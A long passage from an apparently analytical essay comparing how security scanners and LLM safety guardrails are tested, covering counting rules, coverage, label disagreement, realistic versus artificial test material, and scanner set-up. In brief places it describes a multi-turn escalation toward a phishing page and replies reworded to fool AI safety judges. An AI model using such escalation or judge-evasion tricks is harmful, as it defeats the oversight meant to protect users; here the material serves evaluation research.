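Tools give even simple flaws different names. Okun and colleagues found 221 different weakness names in the SATE 2009 reports, but only 83 valid CWE numbers. Some tools used several names for one number, and 81 names came without a valid number. Six of the weaknesses in one Java program were cases of HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a server's reply so that the browser reads part of it as a separate reply. Some tools called these cross-site scripting, which is a different CWE entry. That name isn't simply a mistake, because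 response splitting can lead to cross-site scripting.

It can also be hard to tell whether reports that give different locations describe the same flaw. In SATE 2008, one tool described a scripting flaw as a path of 13 steps that began at line 304 of a file. A human reviewer from a firm that took part alongside the toolmakers reported the function that starts at line 292. The two reports had no code statement in common, yet the NIST researchers considered them arguably the same flaw.

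### Counting paths and counting messages

One tool issued four warnings that Nagios, a network monitoring program, might use a piece of memory after releasing it. The code released the memory in two places and used it in two later places, and a path ran from each release to each use. The warnings were wrong, but even if they had been right, it was unclear how many flaws to count. The NIST researchers thought four was too many and one too few, and they saw no symmetrical way to group the four paths into two flaws.

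Black argues in *Problems Counting Weaknesses from Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE)* that "one weakness" cannot have a well-defined meaning in most production code. One of his tentative ideas is to count the sources and the sinks and take the smaller number. This rule gives two for Nagios. It would give one for a case in the web server lighttpd, where about 70 warnings pointed to a single statement that copies text. The rule is appealing because a programmer can usually repair the code with that many fixes or fewer.

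The rule for counting warnings can greatly change a tool's precision. Christey saw cases where one tool reported a single bug and another reported 20 for the same problem. Suppose a scanner finds ten real flaws and makes one mistake, which it reports separately for each of 20 inputs. Its precision is 10 out of 30 (33%) if the tester counts every warning, but 10 out of 11 (91%) if the tester merges the 20 false warnings into one.

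NIST changed its matching rules between rounds. In 2008, analysts treated two warnings as separate if they ended at the same statement but started from different variables. In 2009, they matched such pairs as "weakly related", so the same two warnings could raise the overlap after lowering it the year before.

Guardrail testers don't have to do this matching, but they have to choose which text to score. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how banks word their security alerts, then asks for a sample, and then for a version with a link to a page that collects passwords. A guardrail that checks each message separately has no reason to flag the first two, while one that reads the whole conversation should flag it. The exchange counts as three cases, one of them harmful, if testers score each message, but as a single harmful case if they score the conversation.

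The unit of counting also affects false alarm rates. If a guardrail wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless conversations with 20 user messages. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. Even so, a tester cannot compare a rate per message with a rate per conversation.

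WildGuard gives three verdicts for a single exchange: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. Two guardrails can look more or less alike depending on which part of the exchange a tester scores. For example, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged similar shares of the Bengali prompts but very different shares of the replies.

### Coverage and applicable recall

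A tool may also miss a flaw because its makers never meant it to look for that type. Coverage is the share of the flawed test cases whose type the tool supports. Applicable recall is recall on those cases alone. If the tool finds nothing outside the types it supports, then

$$\text{recall} = \text{coverage} \times \text{applicable recall}$$

Tool M in the SATE V report, which identifies tools only by letter, is an extreme example. On the artificial Java cases, it had an applicable recall of 78% and an overall recall of 2%. Dividing the second by the first gives a coverage of about 2.6%. Out of every 1,000 flawed cases, about 26 had a flaw type that Tool M supported, and it found about 20 of those.

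Tool M's makers could truthfully advertise the 78% figure, and a competitor could cite 2% for the same tool just as truthfully. The first figure is useful to a company that already has a general scanner and wants a second one for the flaws Tool M specialises in. A company that plans to run only one scanner needs the second figure, though the mix of flaws in its own code will differ from the mix in the test.

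Applicable recall also depends on how the tester decides which types a tool supports. The tester could use the toolmaker's own list, but a toolmaker could leave out the types its tool handles badly. The tester could instead count a type as supported if the tool found at least one case of it. A rule that never works would then drop out of the calculation, and the tool would score higher than if the rule had worked once.

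Guardrails with fixed categories raise the same issue. The table compares the lists that the developers of three guardrails from 2024 published:

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 (14 categories) | ShieldGemma (4) | WildGuard (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Non-violent crimes | None | Fraud and assisting illegal activities |
| Cyberattacks | Non-violent crimes | None | Cyberattacks |
| Suicide | Suicide and self-harm | Dangerous content | Mental health crisis |
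| False information | Only elections and defamation | None | Two categories |
| Copyright violations | Intellectual property | None | Copyright violations |
| Hate speech | Hate | Hate speech | Toxic language and hate speech |

ShieldGemma's four policies don't cover fraud, so including fraud in a test will lower its overall recall however well it applies those policies. Leaving fraud out would be a fairer test of its detection skill, but would show less accurately how well it would protect a bank.

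Categories don't line up one to one, either. Llama Guard 3 puts fraud and hacking under one heading, while WildGuard's developers separate them. WildGuard itself returns no category, and ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time, so the tester has to run all four checks and combine them. In practice, testers mostly compare just the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". This avoids SATE's naming problem but can hide disagreement, as when two guardrails flag the same reply, one for an insult in the first line and the other for the bomb recipe below it.

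Guardrails also have less clearly defined coverage than scanners. A scanner with no rule for SQL injection will not report it, but a guardrail that learned from examples may flag texts outside its categories because they resemble texts within them. ShieldGemma, for example, flagged some replies about cyberattacks in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The formula above is therefore only approximate for guardrails.

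### When both verdicts are defensible

Even two tools that check the same line for the same flaw can reach opposite verdicts because they make different assumptions. CodeSonar, a commercial scanner, assumes by default that a request for memory can fail, so it warns wherever a program uses the result without checking it. Paul Anderson of GrammaTech, which makes CodeSonar, considers these warnings correct because running out of memory is a real error that a program should handle. But he notes that some users find them useless because their software runs on machines that almost never run out of memory.

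After SATE 2008, Anderson ran CodeSonar again with the opposite assumption, that memory allocation always succeeds. The number of null-pointer warnings fell by 167 on lighttpd but by only 3 on Nagios, whose programmers already check whether allocation succeeded. The new assumption made those checks unnecessary, so CodeSonar issued 117 more warnings about redundant conditions on Nagios. The better setting depends on how a program's developers write their code and where they expect it to run.

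The SATE analysts also needed assumptions to judge whether a warning was correct. Christey describes an overflow that occurs only if someone types an overlong command into a program meant for administrators. One analyst might call the warning true because the overflow is real, while another might call it false because an administrator already controls the machine. The analysts eventually agreed to judge warnings as if the tool had full information about the code but none about the environment where the code runs, which made this warning true. In 2009 they added a category for warnings that were true but insignificant.

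A tool can also be right for the wrong reason. In another of Christey's examples, a program checks a file name for the characters `../`, which an attacker could use to reach other folders, but it decodes the name only after the check. An attacker can get the characters through by encoding them. A scanner that overlooks the check will report the flaw, and a tester will count the report as correct. The same scanner would presumably also warn about a program that performs the check properly.

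For guardrails, the operator's policy takes the place of these assumptions. The verdict on NVIDIA's cholesterol question depends on that policy, so recording only one answer for it in a test means choosing a policy, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### Second looks at the answers

After the SATE 2009 workshop, Okun and colleagues went back over all 521 warnings that they had selected for analysis. They applied the same written criteria as before and changed 131 of their verdicts, or 25%. On one program, a chat client, they changed 44%. Their table of changes shows where the criteria were hardest to apply:

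| Change of verdict | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Between true and insignificant | 58 |
| Between insignificant and false | 42 |
| Between true and false | 12 |
| To or from unknown | 19 |

The analysts rarely reversed themselves completely. They mostly had trouble deciding whether a correct observation about the code mattered for security, and whether a doubtful one deserved any credit. An attack can show that a flaw exists, but not that it is important. Scanner tests therefore depend on judgement more than the shop example suggests, and in this respect they resemble guardrail tests.

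Whether insignificant warnings counted as correct affected precision more than the errors did. The analysts judged 161 of the 521 warnings true and significant in one pass and 140 in the other. If only those count as correct, precision was between 27 and 31%. Counting true but insignificant warnings as well raises it to 63 or 64% in both passes. The sample favoured severe and unusual warnings, so neither range describes the tools' normal output, but the gap shows how much a precision figure depends on what the tester accepts as a finding.

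Errors in matching were more one-sided. The second look added 104 matches between warnings and removed only 7, which explains why matches between different tools rose from 151 to 211. An analyst searching thousands of warnings can easily overlook a match but will rarely invent one, so hasty analysis makes tools look more different than they are. A smaller check after SATE 2008 showed the same pattern. Of 30 warnings, the analysts had misjudged 5, with mistakes in both directions, and had failed to match 13 with other warnings about the same weakness.

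Artificial test programs have such problems too, and a scanner helped to find mistakes in the Juliet collection. Frama-C analyses C programs and aims to be sound, meaning that when it reports that a line cannot fail in a certain way, this should hold for every possible input. One part of SATE V was reserved for sound tools, and a single incorrect finding would disqualify a tool. NIST therefore had to settle each conflict between Frama-C's findings and Juliet's answers, which revealed flaws in 416 Juliet cases.

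Juliet had more than 60,000 cases in C and C++, so the 416 make up about 0.7% and would barely change an average. They matter more when a ranking is close or a tool supports only a few types of flaw. They can also favor weaker scanners, because a scanner that reports an accidental flaw in supposedly sound code is given a false positive, while one that misses the flaw is scored as correct.

### How far people agree on harm

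Guardrail tests need someone to label each text as harmful or harmless, and people often disagree. Han, Rao, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three annotators judge each of about 1,700 prompts and replies. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges:

| Question | Kappa among annotators |
|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 0.55 |
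| Does the reply refuse it? | 0.72 |
| Is the reply harmful? | 0.50 |

If half the replies were harmful, a kappa of 0.50 would mean that two annotators agreed on three out of four. Agreement was similar for BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels. Its crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time (Ji, Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2023).

The guardrails in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed with kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, and three people might not have agreed much more. The comparison is rough because the texts and the shares of harmful replies differ. The kappas between guardrails on the Bengali material are too low to be explained by the disagreement expected among people.

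A majority vote among annotators settles each label, but the label can still be in doubt. Han and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge their test set, and they reread the items where it disagreed with the human label. This resembles what happened with Frama-C, and it too reveals only errors that the second judge does not share.

Many guardrail developers let a language model write the labels because human labels are slow and expensive. Han and colleagues did this for WildGuard's training data, then checked 500 items against human annotators. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 95% of the labels for refusals, 92% for harmful requests and 82% for harmful replies, with lower agreement on the questions that people found harder.

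AI judges can also be wrong. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour, Lin and Mugunthan (2025) took replies with known labels and changed only their style. The share of harmful replies that a judge passed as safe rose by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered replies specifically to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful reply. Such errors would make an attack on a chatbot look less successful than it was, and would make a guardrail that caught those replies look overcautious.

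How much wrong labels distort a comparison depends on whether one of the guardrails makes the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test are wrong. Guardrail A correctly classifies 95% of the texts, and its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. Guardrail B correctly classifies only 90%, but it was trained on labels from the model that also labelled the test, and it makes exactly the same mistakes as that model. Its measured accuracy is 100%. Real guardrails will not copy a labelling model this perfectly, but the example shows why a tester should not take labels from a model that also labelled the training data for one of the guardrails being compared.

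Scanner tests have had a milder version of this problem whenever their list of known flaws came from the tools' own warnings, as it did in SATE 2009.

### Whether a written policy settles the matter

Defenders of guardrail tests can reply that the term "harmful" is too vague. If the tester writes down a policy, anyone can check whether a text violates it, much as anyone can check whether an attack on a web shop works. Guardrails that take the operator's policy as an input suit this approach.

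Some of the agreement data support this argument, such as the kappa of 0.79 between the two general-purpose models that shared a rubric in the Bengali study. WildGuard allows a cleaner comparison because the same annotators judged the same exchanges, and they agreed more on whether a reply refused than on whether it was harmful. A refusal is usually visible in the reply's wording, whereas harm depends on what somebody might do with the reply.

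But the BeaverTails crowdworkers also had written guidelines, with 14 categories of harm, and still disagreed on nearly one answer in five. The SATE analysts were judging code, had several pages of criteria and had discussed them with each other, yet they changed a quarter of their verdicts without changing the criteria. Most of those changes involved the word "insignificant". A policy that forbids "dangerous" advice will probably have the same problem. Labels should be more consistent if the policy instead forbids naming a dose or giving steps that someone could follow, but it will then miss harmful texts that its writers did not foresee.

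High agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems when the judges are language models. Two models with similar training may read an ambiguous rule the same way, and their kappa would be high even if the person who wrote the rule meant something else. Only that person, or someone with authority to interpret the policy, can say which reading is correct.

A written policy does at least make one common error easy to spot, which is scoring a guardrail against labels that follow somebody else's rules. Inan, Upasani, Chi and colleagues (2023), in the paper that introduced the original Llama Guard, tested it on a collection that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect tool:

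| Guardrail | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and a few examples | 0.872 |

All three Llama Guard rows used the same model and test texts. Llama Guard ranked below or above OpenAI's service depending on how much of OpenAI's policy the testers put into Llama Guard's instructions.

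## Artificial, collected and real test material

Testers could avoid many disputes over the right answers by writing the flaws themselves, but then they would be testing scanners on programs that nobody uses. Over five rounds of SATE, NIST's researchers came to see this trade-off as part of a wider problem. *Evaluating Bug Finders* lists three properties that a good test set for scanners needs. It has to resemble the software that companies run, because real code tends to be more complex than code written for a test. It needs many examples of each type of flaw, because a tool that misses the only example in a small test will rank badly even if it usually finds that type. It also needs full ground truth, so that testers can count what the tools missed.

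A large production program with every flaw identified would have all three properties. No such program exists, and the NIST researchers thought that creating one would take immense resources. Testers can easily get material with two of the properties, though, and each combination supports different measurements:

| | Production software | Software with known CVEs | Artificial programs |
|---|---|---|---|
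| Realistic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ground truth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Recall | No | Partly | Yes |
| Precision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discrimination rate | No | Partly | Yes |
| Overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The discrimination rate requires two versions of the same code, one with a flaw and one with it repaired. A tool gets credit only if it warns about the flawed version and not the repaired one. A tool that warned about everything would have 100% recall and 50% precision, since such pairs contain as many flawed places as sound ones, but its discrimination rate would be 0%.

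Software with known CVEs has ground truth only for those flaws. A warning that matches none of them may still point to a real, unreported flaw, so a tester can't count it as false or calculate precision. Artificial programs support every measurement in the table, but "yes" means only that a tester can calculate the measurement, not that the result will hold for real software.

### What artificial programs leave out

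Experts wrote short templates, each with a flaw, for the Juliet collection, and a generator combined them with various code structures so that the effect of structure on the tools could be seen. In SATE V, the tools found on average about 20% of the flaws in the plainest C cases, about 16% when the generator had added control structures such as branches or loops, and about 9% when the data took a more complicated route, for instance through another function or a pointer. Real programs combine many such structures, so recall on them would probably be lower still.

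Precision was also generally higher on artificial programs. Four tools analysed both the artificial Java cases and two real programs, the chat server Openfire and the wiki software JSPWiki, and three of them had a precision of about 90% on the artificial cases. All else being equal, precision should be lower on real code, because Juliet has about one sound case for every flawed one, while a real program has far more sound code that a tool can wrongly flag. The tools also did better on Openfire than on JSPWiki, so a result from one real program may not hold for another.

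Individual tools' results can change even more than the averages. Tool M, the specialist in SATE V, had an applicable recall of 78% on artificial Java cases but found none of the CVEs in the real Java programs. Tool L did better on the CVEs than on the artificial cases. Tool M's rules may still work on real code, since a specialist can score zero when the few CVEs in a test are of types it doesn't cover. Even so, the 78% would have given a buyer a poor estimate of what Tool M would find in those programs.

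### Seven Java scanners on 165 known vulnerabilities

The most detailed comparison of artificial and real material comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*. They started with 161 Java scanners and kept seven after removing those that were commercial, unmaintained, unsuited to automated runs, not focused on security or poorly documented. They ran the seven on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,415 flawed and 1,325 sound cases, and on a new collection of 165 open-source programs, each with one known CVE and a patched version. Building the new collection took 13.5 person-months, plus another three to check the locations of the flaws and patches.

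The abstract states that the selected tools can detect only 12.7% of real vulnerabilities. This is the score of the best single tool, Horusec, which found 21 of the 165, rather than an average or combined result. The mean for the seven tools works out at about 6%. Together they found 48 and missed 117, or 70.9%.

In the strict column below, a detection means that a tool flagged a method (Java's term for a function) containing the flaw and reported the right type of weakness. In the lenient column, any warning in an affected file counts.

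| Tool | F1 on OWASP Benchmark | CVEs found, strict | CVEs found, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 3 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 34 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 60 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 24 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 57 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 | 22 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 29 |

Contrast ranked first on the artificial test and last on the real one. Across the seven tools, the rank correlation between F1 and strictly counted CVEs is about −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Contrast, the correlation is about 0.5, so this small sample shows that artificial tests can badly misrank a particular tool, but not that they are useless for ranking.

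The two scores also measure different things, since F1 includes false alarms and the CVE counts do not. Because the OWASP Benchmark has about as many flawed cases as sound ones, a tool that flagged every case would have an F1 of 68%, higher than the scores of four of the seven scanners.

The patched versions provide a rough check on whether the tools had recognised the flaws. SpotBugs issued the same warning on the patched version for 16 of its 17 finds, compared with 6 of 21 for Horusec. Excluding these finds leaves Horusec with 15, CodeQL with 6, Semgrep with 5, SonarQube with 4, SpotBugs with 1 and the other two tools with none. SpotBugs falls from second place to fifth, although its recall is unchanged.

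Most of the misses were not due to missing rules. Li and colleagues found that no tool had a relevant rule for 3 of the 117 missed vulnerabilities and judged about one in seven to be hard for any static tool. For most of the rest, at least one tool had a relevant rule, but the rule was too crude for the code in question. Their examples of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, show the difference. Simplified, they look like this:

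```
Artificial case:
    name = cookie.getValue()
    open(FOLDER + name)

Real case:
    Resource(path):
        this.path = clean(path)

    getURL():
        return load(this.path)
```

In the artificial case, the untrusted name reaches the dangerous function a few lines later. In the real case, one method stores the path and another uses it later, so the scanner has to connect the two. It also has to work out that `clean` doesn't remove everything an attacker could use. SpotBugs and CodeQL found all the path traversal cases in the OWASP Benchmark but only 16.7% of the corresponding CVEs.

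The real collection has its own biases. Nearly a quarter of its vulnerabilities (38 of 165) involved the same type of flaw in a single library, jackson-databind, so they came close to repeating one test. The tools found none of them. Without these 38, the combined miss rate falls from 71% to 62%, which is still high.

CVEs may also make scanners look worse than they are. A flaw gets a CVE only if it survives until release and someone reports it later. If the developers were already using a scanner, they would have fixed many of the flaws it could find, leaving mostly those it missed. Recall on CVEs would then underestimate how much a scanner helps a team that has never used one.

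A tool can also identify a known vulnerability without analysing the faulty code. One component of Horusec looks up the versions of the libraries a program uses, and it matched another 49 of the CVEs. Li and colleagues rightly left these out of Horusec's score, because the lookup would not find a flaw that nobody had reported.

### Injecting flaws into real programs

NIST tried to get all three properties by adding many artificial flaws to real programs. The programs would provide realism, the number of flaws would make the statistics more reliable, and the testers would know where the flaws were. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* announced a new approach to test material for SATE VI, and *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes how it went.

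Others had already tried injection, with mixed results. The US intelligence research agency IARPA had made 7,770 test cases by inserting snippets of flawed code into 16 open-source programs, but the snippets were unrelated to what the programs did. A tool called EvilCoder uses static analysis to find places where it can weaken a program's security checks. Its test cases could bias a comparison of static scanners, because they contain the kinds of flaw that static analysis can trace.

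NIST wanted its injected flaws to use the program's existing data, look like a human programmer's mistakes and occur only for a narrow range of inputs, because developers would have noticed a flaw that occurred all the time. Each flaw also needed an input that proved it was real. For Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, the researchers collected 49 existing bugs from its bug tracker and injected another 26. Of the eleven tools that analysed Wireshark, three found none of the 75 bugs. The other eight found on average 9% of the existing bugs and 29% of the injected ones.

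The ranking changed too. Tool F found 42% of the injected bugs, more than any other tool, but only 2% of the existing ones, which put it seventh of the eight. Tool C led on the existing bugs with 18% and found 31% of the injected ones. No tool had higher recall on the existing bugs than on the injected ones.

The difference was smaller or even reversed for some types of bug. These are averages for the same eight tools, and one bug can count under more than one type:

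| Type of bug | Existing bugs found | Injected bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors | 9% of 28 | 11% of 16 |
| Pointer errors | 12% of 13 | 32% of 20 |
| Calculation errors | 19% of 8 | 0% of 4 |

Delaitre and colleagues explain part of the overall gap by complexity. They rated each bug by how difficult it should be for static analysis:

| Complexity | Existing bugs | Injected bugs | Average recall, all bugs |
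|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 29 | 4 | 9% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 6% |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | 1% |

Based on these figures, if recall depended only on complexity, the tools would find about 13% of the existing bugs and 21% of the injected ones. Complexity therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the actual gap in recall, and perhaps less, because most of the low-complexity bugs were injected and may have been easy to find for other reasons.

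The injected bugs were mostly either simple or nearly impossible to detect. Nine of the ten extreme bugs added ten times the length of a network packet to a valid memory address, and a static tool has almost no way to determine that the new address is out of range. Without the ten extreme ones, average recall on the injected bugs would have been about 47% instead of 29%. The 29% is an average over two groups of bugs, neither of which resembles the existing ones.

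Making realistic repaired versions was also difficult. For Sakai, a learning management system, NIST created SQL injection flaws by replacing safe database commands with commands assembled from strings. The repaired version restored the safe commands. A crude rule that flags any command assembled from strings could therefore tell the versions apart every time. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the repaired version should also have assembled its commands from strings, but with properly cleaned input.

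For Wireshark, NIST chose the injection sites by hand from a tool's suggestions, but for the database program SQLite it used a mostly automated injector. Many of the SQLite bugs depended on a variable that the program sets once and an attacker can never change. Some repairs also made the dangerous line impossible to reach, so a tool that skipped unreachable code would have appeared to recognize the repairs. Automation made it easier to produce enough cases but made them less realistic.

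### Scanners that use language models

Most of these results are for scanners with handwritten rules. A language model could help with some of these scanners' weaknesses, such as by working out what a project's own cleaning function does. *IRIS* (Ziyang Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025) used a model to identify sources and sinks in a program, ran CodeQL with those lists and then had the model filter the warnings. On 120 known vulnerabilities in real Java projects, CodeQL alone found 27 (23%), while CodeQL combined with GPT-4 found 55 (46%) and had a slightly lower share of false warnings.

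CodeQL found only 7% of the CVEs in the earlier Java study. The 120 vulnerabilities in *IRIS* were all of four types that suit data tracking, whereas the earlier collection was much broader. The two studies also counted detections differently. The choice of real vulnerabilities can therefore change a scanner's recall as much as adding a language model does.

Models that judge code directly have also done much worse on some collections of real code than on others. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on two collections of functions from real projects. Its F1 was 68% on an older collection and 3% on a new one with more accurate labels, fewer duplicates and a more realistic share of flawed functions. GPT-4 did little better than guessing when it had to tell flawed functions from their patched versions.

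GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far better at finding flaws in real software. The older results show that using language models was not enough to close the gap between test scores and performance on real code, but we can't use them to estimate how large the gap is now. Known CVEs are also a weaker test for language models than for handwritten rules, because a model may have read about the vulnerability and its fix during training.

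### Where guardrail test texts come from

Guardrail testers face a similar choice of material. The table gives the closest match in scanner tests for each kind of text:

| Texts | Closest match for scanners | Realistic | Enough cases | Ground truth | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompts | Artificial programs | Often not | Yes | Intended label, which may be wrong | Recall and false positive rate on chosen topics |
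| Published attack collections | Injected flaws | Partly | Yes | Mostly for harmful texts | Recall against known attacks |
| Logged traffic | Production software | Yes | Yes, except for rare harms | Only after people label it | Precision and false positive rate; recall if the labelled sample is random |
| Reported incidents | Known CVEs | Yes | No | For the reported cases | Checking for known failures |

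Logged traffic has an advantage over production software because people can read a random sample of messages and label every one. Lin and colleagues (2023) did something close to this for *ToxicChat*, which contains about 10,000 messages that users sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% of the messages, or roughly 700, were toxic. A single test set for guardrails can therefore come close to having all three properties if the annotators agree and the harm is common enough.

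Collecting examples of rare harms takes a lot of labeling. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a tester needs about 300,000 labels to get 300 harmful examples. Testers can reduce this work by having people read only the messages that an existing filter flags as suspicious. Lin and colleagues did this by using moderation services to set aside messages that were very likely harmless. However, harmful messages that the filters miss will get the wrong label. NIST ran the same risk when it drew up its list of flaws from the scanners' own warnings.

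Reported incidents and attack collections can also be biased against a particular guardrail. Suppose guardrails A and B each catch 80% of harmful texts and make independent errors. An operator that uses A collects the harmful texts that A missed and tests both guardrails on them. A will score 0% and B 80%, although they are equally good. An attack collection has a milder version of this bias if it includes only prompts that had worked against certain models or filters. Testers therefore need to know which defences the texts had already got past.

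Large guardrail benchmarks mix these sources. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 safety datasets, including new ones in German, French, Italian and Spanish. In its tests, a general-purpose model could compete with specialised guardrails of similar size. Using 40 datasets reduces the influence of any single one, but they aren't a random sample of what users write, so an average across them gives weight to the topics and attacks that researchers have chosen to publish. Some of the datasets contain only unsafe texts, so they can measure recall but not false alarms.

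Results from the original Llama Guard paper show how much scores can vary between collections. Its developers measured average precision on three sets of prompts. Their own test set used prompts that people had written for Anthropic while trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. The other two were the collection that OpenAI had labelled and *ToxicChat*:

| Guardrail | Developers' test set | OpenAI's collection | ToxicChat |
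|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

All three tools did worst on the logged traffic. Part of this drop, which resembles the one scanners show on real code, would occur even if the tools recognised harm equally well in every collection. A guardrail with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 94% when half the texts are harmful, but only 55% when 7% are. Average precision can't separate the effect of a lower share of harmful texts from worse detection. Recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold would have made the comparison clearer.

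Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's service was also smaller on *ToxicChat* (0.04) than on the test set from Llama Guard's own developers (0.18). Llama Guard's training data came from the same source as the developers' test set, which probably raised its score on that set.

More recent studies have found large differences even without using logged traffic. In the 2025 robustness study, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell on new prompts by much more than most competing guardrails differ from each other. How many of the Bengali and English prompts Llama Guard 4 flagged depended strongly on language and style. Favouring one style when writing or generating test prompts can therefore change the result considerably. A language model asked for thousands of harmful prompts may well produce many in a similar style, much as Juliet's generator reused its templates.

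Guardrail testers can also learn from NIST's mistake with Sakai. If the harmful prompts in a test mention weapons and the harmless ones are about cooking, a keyword filter will do well. Röttger and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *XSTest*, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts contain words that sound dangerous, such as "kill" in a question about computer processes. To do well on both groups, a guardrail has to recognise what the user wants. These prompts are artificial too, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate on real traffic.

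## Whether the tool was set up to see the test

When a scanner misses a flaw, it may have tested the faulty page and failed to recognise the problem, or it may never have opened the page. Both count as misses in the results. But a tester can often help a tool reach the page, for instance by giving it a password, whereas only the toolmaker can improve poor detection. DAST tools provide the best evidence for telling these failures apart, because the tester's web server can log every request a tool makes.

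### From login to warning

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, ran eleven DAST tools on WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site they had built with sixteen known flaws. Each tool ran three times. In the first run it had only the site's address, and in the second it also had a user name and password. Before the third, a person browsed the site through the tool, visiting the flawed pages, uploading a picture and buying one, so that the tool could record how the site worked.

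With eleven tools and sixteen flaws, there were 176 possible finds. The tools found 33 in the first run. Logging in added 5 and the walk-through another 12, for a total of 50, or 28%. No tool found more than six flaws, and every tool missed the same eight flaws in every run. A group of students with average security skills found all but one of the sixteen.

The published request counts show which tools had at least opened the faulty page. For four of the flaws, they look like this:

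| Flaw | Tools that requested the page, first run | Tools that found the flaw, first run | Tools that requested the page, third run | Tools that found the flaw in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Exposed server files | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Script injection behind a JavaScript form | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Script injection behind a Flash form | 1 | 0 | 11 | 6 |

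Scanners missed the flaw behind the Flash form (Flash was a common format for interactive content) mainly because their crawlers didn't reach it. Six tools found it once a person had led them there. For command injection, the problem was detection. The scanner N-Stalker requested the vulnerable page about 2,000 times in the first run and found nothing.

Six tools never requested the page behind the JavaScript form in the first run, so a tester would naturally have blamed their crawlers. After the walk-through, all six requested it, but none found the flaw. Across these four flaws, the tools made 36 misses in the first run. The tool had never requested the page in 17 of those misses and had requested it in the other 19.

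A scanner can also request the right page and still not test it properly. WackoPicko's guestbook accepts an entry only if the visitor fills in both a name and a comment. The open-source tool w3af left one field blank while it tested the other, so the site rejected its attacks. Burp and N-Stalker didn't recognise the comment box as an input field. No tool managed to upload a picture without help, and three failed even when a person operated them, because their built-in browser or proxy broke the upload.

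Tools could also miss flaws on pages that required a login. Nobody gave them a password for the administrators' area, so they could not see that it assigned session numbers in a guessable order. Five tools registered their own accounts, but in the first run only Hailstorm used one to visit flawed pages that required a login. WackoPicko also has a calendar in which each day links to the next without end, and Grendel-Scan followed the links until it ran out of memory.

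Other misses came from the choice of test input. The command injection flaw produces no visible output on the page, so a tool has to find it indirectly. Burp injected a command that kept the server busy and detected the slow response. Another flaw let visitors open any user's profile by changing a number in the address. Only three tools tried a number other than 1, and only one of those tried a number that worked.

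In two cases the attack succeeded but the tool reported nothing. WebInspect posted a comment containing a working attack script, and NTOSpider logged in to the administrators' area with "admin" as both user name and password. More set-up by the tester would not have helped in either case.

More set-up also brought more false alarms. The eleven tools produced 256 in the first run and 365 in the third. WebInspect produced most of these, but the total for the other ten also rose, from 41 to 68.

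In *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (2010), Bau, Bursztein and colleagues tested eight leading scanners on their own application and on old versions of popular applications. Many of the scanners missed stored attacks, in which the site saves the malicious input and displays it later. That fits the WackoPicko results, because a stored attack gives a tool more chances to fail. The site has to accept the input, and the tool then has to visit the page that displays it and recognise its own attack.

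### Suto's comparisons and the vendors' objections

The best-known dispute over set-up concerns two comparisons by Larry Suto, a security consultant. In 2007, Suto ran the scanners NTOSpider, AppScan and WebInspect on three web applications and used a monitoring program to record how much of each application's code they exercised. NTOSpider came first. SPI Dynamics, the maker of WebInspect, published a rebuttal, which a WebInspect user summarised in *Web-applicatoin Vulnerability Scanners War* (2007). The company argued that Suto's method was inaccurate and that a knowledgeable person has to guide a scanner at every step.

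Some critics also disliked code coverage as a measure. In a comment on the blog of Watchfire, AppScan's maker (2007), Romain Gaucher said he would rather have a tool that covers 20% of an application and finds 80% of its flaws than one that has high coverage but finds few. Doupé and colleagues avoided this problem by counting visits to the flawed pages instead of measuring how much code ran.

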